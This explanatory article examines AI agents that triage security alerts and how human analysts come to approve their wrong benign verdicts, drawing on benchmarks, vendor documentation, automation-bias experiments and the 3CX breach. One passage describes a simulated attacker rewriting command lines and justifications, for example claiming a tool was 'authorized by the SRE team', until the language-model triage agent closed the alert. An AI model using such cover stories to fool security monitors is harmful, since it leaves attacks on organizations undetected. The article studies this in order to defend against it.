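# When security analysts approve wrong AI verdicts on alerts

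## How an alert gets an AI verdict and where a person approves it

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work begins with alerts, which are messages from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. An alert might follow an employee's report of a strange email, a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, or a server running a command that intruders often use. The SOC's analysts first triage each alert, which means they either close it as harmless or pass it on for investigation. Software vendors now sell AI agents, built on large language models, that also triage alerts. Microsoft introduced one for suspicious emails in March 2025, and Google, Elastic and CrowdStrike offer others.

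The agent's verdict classifies an alert as benign (harmless) or malicious (part of an attack). A benign verdict on a real attack is a false negative, and a malicious verdict on harmless activity is a false positive. SOC staff also call an alert a false positive when a detection tool has fired on harmless activity, so a product that labels an alert "False Positive" has returned a benign verdict. "Benign" is also a loose term. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system of several cooperating language-model agents that sorts alerts needing no action into four categories: expected behavior that looks suspicious, flawed detection rules, faulty data, and too little evidence to judge.

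Many organizations require a person to accept or reject the AI's verdict before it takes effect. How well this protects them depends on how often that person rejects wrong verdicts.

The pressure to hand triage to a model comes from the volume of alerts. Vectra AI (2026), a vendor of threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 security practitioners and managers. According to Techzine, an IT news site, respondents reported 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before, and 63% of them went unaddressed. Triage took an average of 2.5 hours a day, and 41% of respondents spent more than three. If the 2.5 hours covered a whole team's work, each of the roughly 1,100 addressed alerts would get about eight seconds, so the figure presumably describes one person's day, or else teams close many alerts in bulk. AI already handled an average of 17% of the load, by respondents' own estimate.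 Vectra AI sells an AI product to reduce alert fatigue, so its numbers call for some caution.

Vendors also estimate how long a single alert takes. Microsoft says that 90% of reported phishing emails are harmless and that reviewing one takes up to 30 minutes, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025). Google says a manual analysis typically takes 30 minutes and claims its agent, which has investigated more than five million alerts, takes 60 seconds, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

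### One login alert, from detection to closure

Suppose one account signs in from two places more than 500 miles apart, too quickly for anyone to have made the trip. Wei and colleagues use that distance as a triage criterion. The account's owner may be using a network relay that hides their real location, or someone may have stolen the password. Elastic, a security software company, has published the route that alerts take through its own SOC, which a login alert can illustrate.

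Before any model runs, ordinary database queries fetch the investigation guide that engineers wrote for the detection rule, the account owner's personnel record, and the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the past 30 days. Elastic treats people who joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90 as higher risk, so the personnel record can change how suspicious the login looks.

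Three language-model agents then work in turn. The Pattern Finder compares the new alert with closed cases and adds the rule's history to the assessment, for example that the rule has fired 50 times and analysts judged 48 of the alerts harmless. An investigation agent follows the engineers' guide, searches the logs, looks for other alerts within about five minutes of the login, and returns a verdict with a confidence percentage and a reason of at most 50 words. A summarizer turns the result into a note for the case file and the team's Slack channel. Elastic instructs the summarizer to write a digest of one or two sentences "Written for an analyst who has 5 seconds".

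The analyst then decides whether to accept the AI's verdict. One click on the "Close Case: AI Correct" button in the Slack message assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes the case. An analyst who disagrees chooses a different closure reason and can write down where the AI went wrong. The case file records the AI's verdict and confidence alongside the analyst's closure reason.

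Elastic instructs the Pattern Finder to treat the analyst's closure reason as the truth about past cases. An analyst who approves a wrong benign verdict therefore creates a false precedent, which the agents will use as evidence whenever the same rule fires in the next 30 days.

### Four arrangements

In Elastic's internal process, a person reviews every alert before it is closed. Other arrangements let some verdicts take effect without human review. Vendors' 2026 documentation shows that products differ in which arrangement they use and often let the customer choose.

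The most cautious design requires a person's approval before anything takes effect. Elastic ships its commercial triage feature this way. According to Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, the software adds a note with its classification, confidence and rationale, and automatic closing stays off until a customer turns it on. CrowdStrike likewise supplies a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation, and leaves customers to escalate, close or route the alert by their own rules. Some vendors instead require approval for actions. An agent from Palo Alto Networks pauses at any step marked as sensitive until a user approves or declines it. Approving an action is a different task from approving a verdict. A closed alert triggers no action, so a wrong benign verdict never reaches an approval step that covers only actions.

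In Microsoft's documented setup for its Security Alert Triage Agent, the agent leaves only malicious verdicts for a person to review. When an employee reports an email as phishing, the agent assigns the alert to itself, tags the incident and analyzes the evidence. If it finds a false alarm, it classifies the alert as a False Positive and resolves it. If it finds an attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. In both cases it writes out its reasoning and a graph of its steps, and Microsoft's audit logs record its actions. Analysts can change a classification, but they aren't required to review the alerts the agent resolves. The agent is generally available for reported emails and in preview for certain cloud and identity alerts, such as password spraying. Microsoft tested the agent, then limited to phishing, with 167 security analysts in a randomized trial published in November 2025.

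Elastic's feature works similarly once a customer enables auto-closure, which closes an alert on the model's verdict before any person looks at it. It closes only alerts that the model classifies as false positives with confidence above a threshold the customer sets. UnderDefense (2026), which sells SOC services, claims to auto-close at least 95% of investigations as false positives and to bring in a person for the rest. Auto-closure is meant to leave analysts more attention for attacks, but it also means that they see alerts wrongly judged malicious and not those wrongly closed as benign.

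When the AI closes alerts automatically, analysts can check a sample afterward. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a runbook for SOC staff, has analysts do this periodically and lists the share of closures they reverse as a metric to track. Elastic advises customers to watch for "true-positive escapes" (real attacks that the software has closed) more closely than for a shrinking queue, and Microsoft gives reviewers a tag to filter by and a log of every step. Neither vendor prescribes sampling or sets a sample size or schedule. Each team therefore decides whether to sample, and the vendors' pages can't show how many do.

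Under full autonomy, the system also acts on malicious verdicts without a person's approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends a setting that lets the software remove or contain whatever it has determined to be malicious, but the June 2024 version of the page covers an older line of automation than the triage agent. A sample workflow in Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, which uses a language model, comes close to full autonomy. It closes an alert when the verdict is benign with high confidence, and sends the alert to an analyst when the verdict is benign with low or medium confidence. A malicious verdict leads to steps such as isolating a computer or blocking a user. The sample shows no approval before those steps, though a customer could add one, and Google Cloud presents the design as keeping customers in charge of critical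 actions. UnderDefense says a fully autonomous SOC is not possible in 2026.

In several of these products, a confidence score determines whether a person sees the alert at all. The same system produces both the score and the verdict, so a wrong verdict with a high score skips human review.

### How often the verdict is wrong

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded enterprise logs, which contained a multi-stage attack, through a working log-search system. They then gave a sample of 1,247 of the resulting alerts to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of April 2025. The model received one alert at a time, searched the logs for further evidence, and either escalated the alert or dismissed it. Of five ways of organizing its work, the simplest did best: a single pass with at most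 three searches. Its published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Model's verdict: malicious | Model's verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 134 | 91 | 225 |
| Harmless | 1 | 1,021 | 1,022 |
| Total | 135 | 1,112 | 1,247 |

Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are right, here 134 of 135, or 99%. Recall is the share of real attack alerts that the model catches, here 134 of 225, or 60%. The model wrongly labeled the other 91, or 40%, as benign. An analyst who reviewed only this model's malicious verdicts would see one wrong verdict and none of the 91 missed attack alerts.

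Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also hides the problem. It is 93% in this table because most alerts are harmless; a program that called every alert benign would score 82%. CrowdStrike claims over 98% accuracy, measured against its own analysts' decisions. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* explains that Google evaluates its agent by "verdict alignment" with a human expert on the same alert. Elastic reports a rise from 60% to 92% in its own SOC after it gave its agents more context. All three vendors compare the model with a person's judgment across the whole mix of alerts, and none measures performance on real attacks separately. In Elastic's measure, the analyst also chooses the closure reason after seeing the verdict, possibly by pressing a button that declares the AI correct. The dashboard therefore counts a wrong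 verdict as a success if the analyst approves it.

GPT-4.1 missed more attack alerts with each of the other four ways of organizing its work than with the single pass, and with the worst it missed 70.2%. Tsegai and colleagues found no benefit from having the model vote over three independent investigations, criticize its own answer, or write checking questions for itself. Self-criticism corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the checking questions corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

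The logs of these investigations suggest a cause, as the model tended to treat an empty search result as a sign of innocence, although it shows only that one particular search found nothing. The single-pass version dismissed 80% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, against 28% when at least one did. Four of the five methods also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a person may never review a dismissal. Commercial products can have the same imbalance. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that ends its investigation at the first stage if it classifies the alert as low risk.

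Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent challenges each proposed verdict and another demands stronger evidence for a dismissal than for an escalation. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier methods. High miss rates are evidently not inherent to language models. But the team based its design on failures on the same 1,247 alerts it used to test the system, so the 3.1% probably understates the miss rate on new alerts.

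None of these percentages can be taken as the rate in a working SOC. The benchmark covers one attack scenario, which the researchers chose partly for its small number of alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from automated probing of a website for hidden pages and weak points, and only two from an intruder gaining higher privileges. Attack alerts made up 18% of the sample but are a tiny fraction of the alerts a SOC receives. The benchmark also counts alerts individually, but the 91 attack alerts that the model dismissed belonged to the same campaign as the 134 it escalated, so a SOC would quite likely have noticed the intruder anyway.

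In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated an organization of 200 people with 35 log sources, modeled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, and injected attacks along with harmless activity that resembles them. In one two-day run, detection software found 39 of 73 attacks and passed its alerts to a language model, which closed any alert it judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. The two Google models he tested each closed about 90% of the false-positive alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to roughly three. Of the 59 alerts that included attack activity, Gemini 4 closed 21 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31. Some of those attacks had other alerts that stayed open, but 12 of the 39 detected attacks had no alerts left in the analysts' queue with Gemini 4, and 17 had none with flash-lite.

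Every event the model cited was in the material it had received, so invented evidence did not explain the errors. A reviewer who checked only whether the cited events existed would have found no problem with the wrong benign verdicts.

Limits on the model's authority helped, but how much depended on where Canale placed them. When he let flash-lite close an alert only at a confidence of 0.9 or more and a risk score below 0.9, it still closed 17 of the 59 alerts and lost 11 attacks. He then built a fuller pipeline with better detection upstream, which sent high-risk alerts to analysts without a model call. Over three simulated periods, that pipeline detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks on three fresh periods. Confidence thresholds can also fail completely. The small models that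 Canale trained himself gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because of their training examples, so the threshold filtered out nothing.

The simulation differs from working conditions in ways that could make the model look worse or better. Of the 114 alerts that reached the model, 65 were genuine, a far higher share than a real SOC would see. But every system kept complete logs, and the software could always link a person to their devices and accounts. This made the model's task easier than it would be in most companies, and Canale regards the positive results as best cases. The counts of 21 and 31 also rest on a single run. Real intruders can adapt to the model. In another experiment, Canale let a simulated attacker rewrite the text it controlled, such as a command line or a stated justification, and retry after seeing each verdict. Among the attacks that flash-lite had not already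 closed, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. The texts that worked were plausible cover stories, such as one that described a debugging tool as "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SREs are the engineers who keep a service running).

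## Commission errors and omission errors in alert review

An analyst who approves a wrong AI verdict is relying on mistaken automation. Psychologists studied this kind of mistake in aircraft cockpits long before triage agents existed, and they distinguished two errors. A commission error occurs when a person follows wrong automated advice. An omission error occurs when a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the automation did not point it out. Medical researchers have since adopted both terms, but the terms fit alert triage less neatly than they fit a cockpit.

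### Origins in the cockpit

The terms come from 1990s research by Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They called the tendency behind both errors automation bias, which means favoring automated advice over one's own check of the evidence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced the errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias more broadly, as over-reliance on an automated system. That definition is harder to apply, because someone must first decide how much reliance is too much.

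Experienced people also make these errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which pilots flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

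Boredom might explain some of these errors, since people watching gauges for hours miss things with or without a computer. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) therefore compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 such events.

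Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. The researchers told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

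The 41% figure is better supported because the unaided group provides a baseline. The 65% figure has no baseline, since people without the aid had no instructions from it to follow. Aided students did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for unaided students. According to the article's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that was true only where the aid failed. Average performance can improve even when performance falls sharply on the few events that the machine gets wrong.

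Overconfidence in the aid does not explain the result either. The students followed it even though they guessed that only about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Both errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges.

Operators show a related problem, automation complacency, when they watch an automated system less closely than they would watch the same process under manual control, and so detect its failures late or not at all. Some researchers reserve "bias" for following wrong advice and "complacency" for failing to notice a problem when the system gives no advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. A person who pays less attention to the raw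 information may overlook a problem the machine missed or accept an instruction that the information would have shown to be wrong.

Some people open all the information they need and still follow the wrong advice, so too little attention is not always the cause of these errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) describe this in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* as looking but not seeing. A record that an analyst opened the evidence is therefore weak proof that the analyst weighed it.

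### Both errors in one experiment

Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error against a baseline. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree and asked each student to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every list contained one medicine that the patient should not have received. An independent pharmacist judged most of these prescribing errors serious and one potentially lethal.

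The software made no checks for three patients, and the students knew this. For another three, it raised an alert on the harmful medicine. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the harmful medicine and raised an alert on a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

| Share of scenarios in which the student | No software checks | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
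|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the harmful medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

With wrong alerts, students made omission errors at a higher rate than commission errors. But they already missed about half of the harmful medicines when working without alerts, and the faulty software raised the omission rate by 28.7 percentage points. It raised the rate of commission errors, which students rarely made without alerts, by 56.9 points, so wrong advice changed what they did about twice as much as missing advice.

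The 28.7 points are hard to interpret because each faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false one. A student who had just removed the flagged medicine may have assumed the list had no other problems, so the false alert could have caused some of the missed medicines. The students also had little prescribing experience, and no real patient was at risk, so the percentages do not estimate error rates on a hospital ward.

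For a third of the patients, the researchers also interrupted the students while they were reading drug information. The student had to find three facts, remember them and calculate a dose before continuing. With wrong alerts, the omission rate was 79.3% in interrupted scenarios and 79.2% in comparable uninterrupted ones. The commission rate was lower with the interruption, 59.5% against 69.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lyell and colleagues suggest that half-finished orders on the screen helped the students pick up where they had stopped. Lists of eight medicines instead of three had no detectable effect on either error. A single interruption is less demanding than a SOC shift, so the result is weak evidence about analysts who handle alerts all day under pressure.

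The interruption began only when a student was viewing drug information, so students who never opened any were not interrupted, and the researchers left those scenarios out of the comparison. With wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students opened the information. Of these, 59.5% still withheld the safe medicine and 79.3% still prescribed the harmful one. Opening the reference did not prevent these errors, though the students may have looked up a different medicine from the one that mattered.

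### Why a wrong benign verdict fits neither term neatly

In both experiments, wrong advice always called for an action, either pressing a button or withholding a medicine, so anyone who followed it reacted to a problem that did not exist. People missed problems when the machine gave no prompt. Commission errors therefore coincided with false alarms, and omission errors with misses.

A benign verdict does not fit this pairing because it advises the analyst to do nothing. If the analyst approves a wrong benign verdict, they have followed wrong advice and the SOC has missed an attack. Skitka defines a commission error as following an automated directive or warning without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and on that definition the approval is a commission error. Lyell and colleagues counted every harmful medicine that a student failed to stop as an omission error, so their scoring method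 would count the same approval as an omission error.

Separating how an error happened from its result removes the confusion. The analyst either followed wrong advice or received none, and the SOC either missed an attack or treated harmless activity as one.

| | The SOC misses an attack | The SOC treats harmless activity as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The analyst follows wrong advice** | An analyst approves a benign verdict on a login with a stolen password. | An analyst approves a malicious verdict on a routine backup job and cuts the server off from the network. |
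| **The analyst receives no advice** | An intruder copies files without setting off an alert, and analysts who rely on alerts never search the logs. | An analyst browsing the logs mistakes an administrator's maintenance script for an intrusion and locks the account. |

Both errors in the upper row are commission errors. In triage, these are wrong acceptances, in which an analyst approves a wrong verdict. The lower-left cell is an omission error if nobody looked because they relied on the tools. The lower-right cell is an ordinary human mistake, like the 7.4% of scenarios in which students in Lyell's study withheld a safe medicine with no alert to prompt them.

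The upper-left cell matters most when a triage model dismisses real attacks far more often than it flags harmless activity, as GPT-4.1 did on ALERT-BENCH. The older experiments did not cover this cell. Skitka's 65% and Lyell's 64.3% come from people who followed false calls to act, while the 41% and 77.8% come from people who received no prompt. Neither experiment gave anyone an explicit, reasoned statement that a real danger was harmless. Such a statement could mislead more than a missing alert because it supplies an explanation, or less because the analyst at least has the alert on the screen. The percentages from cockpits and hospitals therefore don't show how often analysts approve wrong benign verdicts.

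### Hard cases

When an attack sets off no alert, missing it may not be an omission error. In Canale's simulation, 34 of the 73 attacks never reached the model or an analyst. The students in the 1999 experiment had accurate gauges in front of them and instructions to watch them, but a SOC analyst has only logs far too large to read. If an analyst had the job of searching those logs and stopped because the alert queue was quiet, that is an omission error. If nobody had the job, the organization has a gap in its detection, and training analysts to be more skeptical of the AI will not close it.

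When software automatically closes an alert it wrongly judged benign, there is no commission error, because no analyst received the verdict. To analysts, the case looks the same as an attack that raised no alert. But the software did detect something, and with auto-closure turned off, an analyst could have received the same verdict and committed a commission error by approving it. Whoever turned on auto-closure made the decision that mattered. Statistics on how well analysts review verdicts will not include this attack.

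Approving a wrong recommendation to isolate a server matches the case of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. The analyst follows wrong advice, and the SOC reacts to a threat that isn't there. If there is an intruder, but on a different machine, the approval causes an outage and also leaves the intruder in place, so it falls into both columns of the table.

When an analyst approves verdicts in bulk, each wrong verdict counts as a separate error, because the analyst has accepted advice about each alert. Suppose an analyst approves fifty benign verdicts with one click, and two of them are wrong. The analyst has accepted both wrong verdicts, so the relevant error rate is two out of two. Reporting "two errors in fifty" would be misleading, because the other forty-eight verdicts were correct and gave the analyst no mistake to catch.

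The analyst's thought process may have been closer to an omission error. Someone who reads only the line "50 benign alerts" has not weighed the advice on any one of them and has relied on the list to flag anything unusual. If the analyst would have clicked approve whatever the list contained, this is rubber-stamping, meaning approval that depends little or not at all on whether the verdicts are right. The two-by-two table records the error and its result, but not whether the analyst reviewed the alerts.

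### 3CX: when people dismiss a correct alarm

A different failure occurs when people overrule software that is right. A well-known recent example involves 3CX, which makes software for business phone calls over the internet. In March 2023, attackers whom researchers linked to North Korea put malicious code into the company's desktop app, and the official installer delivered it to customers. This is called a supply chain attack because it reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

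Security products detected the 3CX compromise early. SentinelOne (2023), a security company, stated on March 29 that detections of the 3CX app had spiked from March 22, and that its product had blocked the altered installers and quarantined them by default. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government advisory, also dates the earliest detections to March 22.

Explaining how 3CX handled the warnings, its chief executive, Nick Galea, told CyberScoop in *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products often flagged internet-calling apps and that "we didn't take it that seriously". The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that runs a file past many antivirus engines, and none of them found a virus. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces an email in which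 Galea told The Register that the company therefore considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive, and that a second check a few days later gave the same result. 3CX changed its mind only when CrowdStrike reported the attack in detail.

Galea's accounts are not fully consistent. According to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, he wrote on the company's forum that 3CX had received a report of the issue on the evening of March 29. He may have meant CrowdStrike's findings. His own description of the earlier VirusTotal checks shows that the company had heard of a problem before that evening, and Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, reported from the forum that its support team had known of the detections for a week.

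Evidence about the customers is less direct. Users began discussing the alerts as possible false positives on March 22, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023). Fortinet, a security vendor, says that many organizations set exceptions, which are rules that tell a security product to ignore a program, and that some were too broad. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a customer who complained, "You demolished my call center", after the company's product blocked the app, and says that some customers overrode the block. That account is marketing for the product and doesn't say how many customers did so. The reports describe the same pattern, but none establishes how common it was.

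These customers rejected correct advice from the software. Human-factors researchers call this disuse of automation, and it is neither a commission error nor an omission error. Lyell's students also overrode correct alerts, in 8.3% of scenarios. Their reasons often resembled Galea's. Some explained that the patient regularly took the medicine, so a real warning looked routine. Lyell and colleagues still counted these cases as omission errors, which again shows how a label based on the result can hide what happened.

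3CX rejected a correct malicious verdict from SentinelOne's product because it trusted a wrong benign result from VirusTotal, so it made a commission error while dismissing a correct alarm. The clean scan was also weak evidence. SentinelOne's product reacted to the app's behavior, while an antivirus engine that compares a file with known malware can easily miss something new. GPT-4.1 made a similar inference on ALERT-BENCH when it treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong.

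### Different tests and remedies

A team can test for commission errors by putting known wrong verdicts into the review queue and counting how many the analysts approve. To find out how much the AI contributes to these errors, the team must also give the same alerts, without verdicts, to comparable analysts, because some alerts deceive people as well as models. For example, an intruder's claim that a command was part of an approved repair might persuade an analyst who had never seen the AI's verdict. Lyell's 49.1% baseline shows that the difficulty of the task can account for much of an apparent effect of automation.

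A review queue cannot reveal omission errors, because they concern attacks that never appear in it. To find them, the team has to stage an attack that sets off no alert, or one whose alert the system closes by itself, and see whether anyone finds it. Following Skitka's use of a control group, the team can also measure how often analysts find the same attack with the tool off. Sampling closed alerts also helps, but a reviewer who sees the AI's benign verdict may wrongly accept it, which is a commission error. The sample therefore tests the closures better if the verdict stays hidden until the reviewer has decided.

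Training works differently on the two errors. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students complete the flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. One group was told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, a second was told that they must check, and a third was also told about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, respectively. Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically reliable difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no detectable effect, and neither did having a second crew member.

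None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, possibly because a wrong instruction gives trained people an occasion to remember their training and a missing prompt does not. The benefit was limited even for commission errors, as the best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey judged that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and Lyell and colleagues found little success among the remedies others had tried. A SOC would be unwise to rely on warnings to analysts or a second signature as its main protection against wrong verdicts.

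The promising remedies for commission errors change what analysts do before approving, for example by having them judge the evidence before they see the verdict. Reducing omission errors requires assigning someone to look where the tools reported nothing or improving the detection software. To avoid dismissing real alarms, as happened at 3CX, teams need fewer false alarms and narrow exceptions that expire. These aims can conflict. A team that tunes its model to escalate more alerts will miss fewer attacks at first, but its analysts will see more false alarms and may start to treat real ones as routine.

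Ordinary feedback corrects only some of these mistakes. When a SOC wrongly isolates a server, the people who depend on it complain within minutes, as the call center did when its phones stopped working. A wrongly closed alert produces no complaint, and 3CX did not understand what was happening until another company explained it. A team that adjusts its system based on complaints will reduce its false alarms but learn almost nothing about the attacks it missed.

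## What makes an approval a rubber stamp, and how to tell

An analyst who checks fifty verdicts and finds them all correct leaves the same record as one who approves fifty without reading them. They differ only in what they would have done with a wrong verdict. To tell them apart, a team has to compare how often each analyst accepts right verdicts with how often that analyst accepts wrong ones.

### The gap between two acceptance rates

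An approval is a rubber stamp if the analyst accepts wrong verdicts at the same rate as right ones. Suppose a model issues 10,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong. An analyst who accepts 90% of them at random approves 9,000, including 90 wrong ones. The error rate among the approved verdicts is 1%, the same as before the review. An analyst who accepts 99% of the right verdicts and 20% of the wrong ones approves 9,821, including 20 wrong ones, and cuts the error rate to 0.2%. The gap between the two acceptance rates is zero for the random approver and 79 points for the careful one.

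The catch rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer rejects, which is 80% for the careful analyst. It is not enough by itself, because an analyst who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The gap can mislead too. It is 50 points for an analyst who accepts half of the right verdicts and none of the wrong ones, and also for one who accepts every right verdict and half of the wrong ones. But the first analyst rejects 4,950 right verdicts, which somebody then has to investigate. A team should therefore report both acceptance rates.

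Researchers who study human reliance on AI call a similar concept appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a definition in which a person can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference. They found no agreement on how to measure it. One measure, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a gap of zero between the two rates. For approvals, the difference between the rates is a better measure than the ratio, because a reviewer who accepts 2% of right verdicts and 1% of wrong ones gets the same ratio as one who accepts 100% and 50%.

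### Deference, quick checks and powerless review

Accepting every verdict can be a sensible policy when the model is better at the task than the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of the wrong verdicts and 1% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 verdicts with 100 errors, the reviewer corrects 10 errors but overturns 99 correct verdicts, despite the nine-point gap between the two rejection rates. Whether the review is worthwhile then depends on how serious each kind of error is. Catching ten missed intrusions could easily justify 99 needless investigations, but correcting ten false alarms would not.

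In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) describe a case where deference looks justified. They put 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, and to people recruited online. On the held-out test questions, the model answered 68.9% correctly, and the people's majority vote was correct on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. But the people did slightly better than the model on one set, conversations in which an AI tutor might be steering the user toward something harmful, so deference can be right for most of a task but not all of it.

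An analyst who defers to the model for good reasons produces the same zero gap as one who doesn't care. The two cases differ in whether anyone has evidence that the model outperforms the reviewer on these particular alerts. Even with such evidence, the approval adds no check, so the alerts are in effect closed automatically.

A reviewer can approve a recommendation quickly and still have checked the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes a tool for courts deciding debt cases in which the defendant never responded. For each legal requirement, the tool gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original filing. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the tool were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. The average case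 file is about 55 pages long, and checking a highlighted passage takes far less time than finding it.

This kind of quick check works when the passage on the screen can settle the question, as when a copy of a contract shows that the contract exists. But one log entry that fits an innocent explanation doesn't show that the rest of the logs fit it too. An analyst who only confirms citations may therefore be fast and conscientious but no better than a rubber stamp at catching wrong benign verdicts.

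Some reviewers can recognize a wrong verdict but can't change the outcome. An analyst might reject a verdict of "malicious" an hour after the software has cut the server off from the network. That analyst could show a wide gap and still prevent nothing, so a test of the approval step must also record whether a rejection reopened the alert or stopped the action. Product design also affects what a rejection can change. Stellar Cyber's documentation for its triage feature, *Alert Auto Triage*, explains that analysts can override the verdict on a single alert but not directly on a case, which groups related alerts. When they override an alert, the software reassesses the case.

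### Why a high agreement rate proves little

The agreement rate is the share of verdicts that the reviewer accepts. SOC managers can read it off a dashboard without knowing which verdicts were wrong, and for that reason it can't reveal rubber-stamping. Here are four reviewers of the same 10,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Right verdicts accepted (of 9,900) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 100) | Agreement rate | Catch rate |
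|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 9,900 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 1% at random | 9,801 | 99 | 99% | 1% |
| Makes no mistakes | 9,900 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Accepts 99% of right and 20% of wrong verdicts | 9,801 | 20 | 98.2% | 80% |

The reviewer who accepts everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time. The perfect reviewer agrees 99% of the time, and so does a reviewer who rejects one verdict in a hundred at random. The reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 errors has the lowest agreement rate. Because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, how a reviewer handles the wrong ones can change the agreement rate by at most one percentage point.

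An agreement rate limits the catch rate, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of verdicts they reject. A reviewer who agrees with 99.7% of 10,000 verdicts has rejected 30. If 30 verdicts were wrong, the reviewer may have caught all of them. If 100 were wrong, the catch rate is at most 30%, and if 300 were wrong, at most 10%. To calculate this limit, a team needs a separate estimate of how often the model is wrong.

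### Stellar Cyber's 99.7%

In August 2026 Stellar Cyber announced that its triage software had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time over 124 days of customer trials. The company calls the study independent, but its announcement names no outside body that conducted it and attributes the findings to reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* says instead that customers received the reports, which would suggest that the vendor wrote them.

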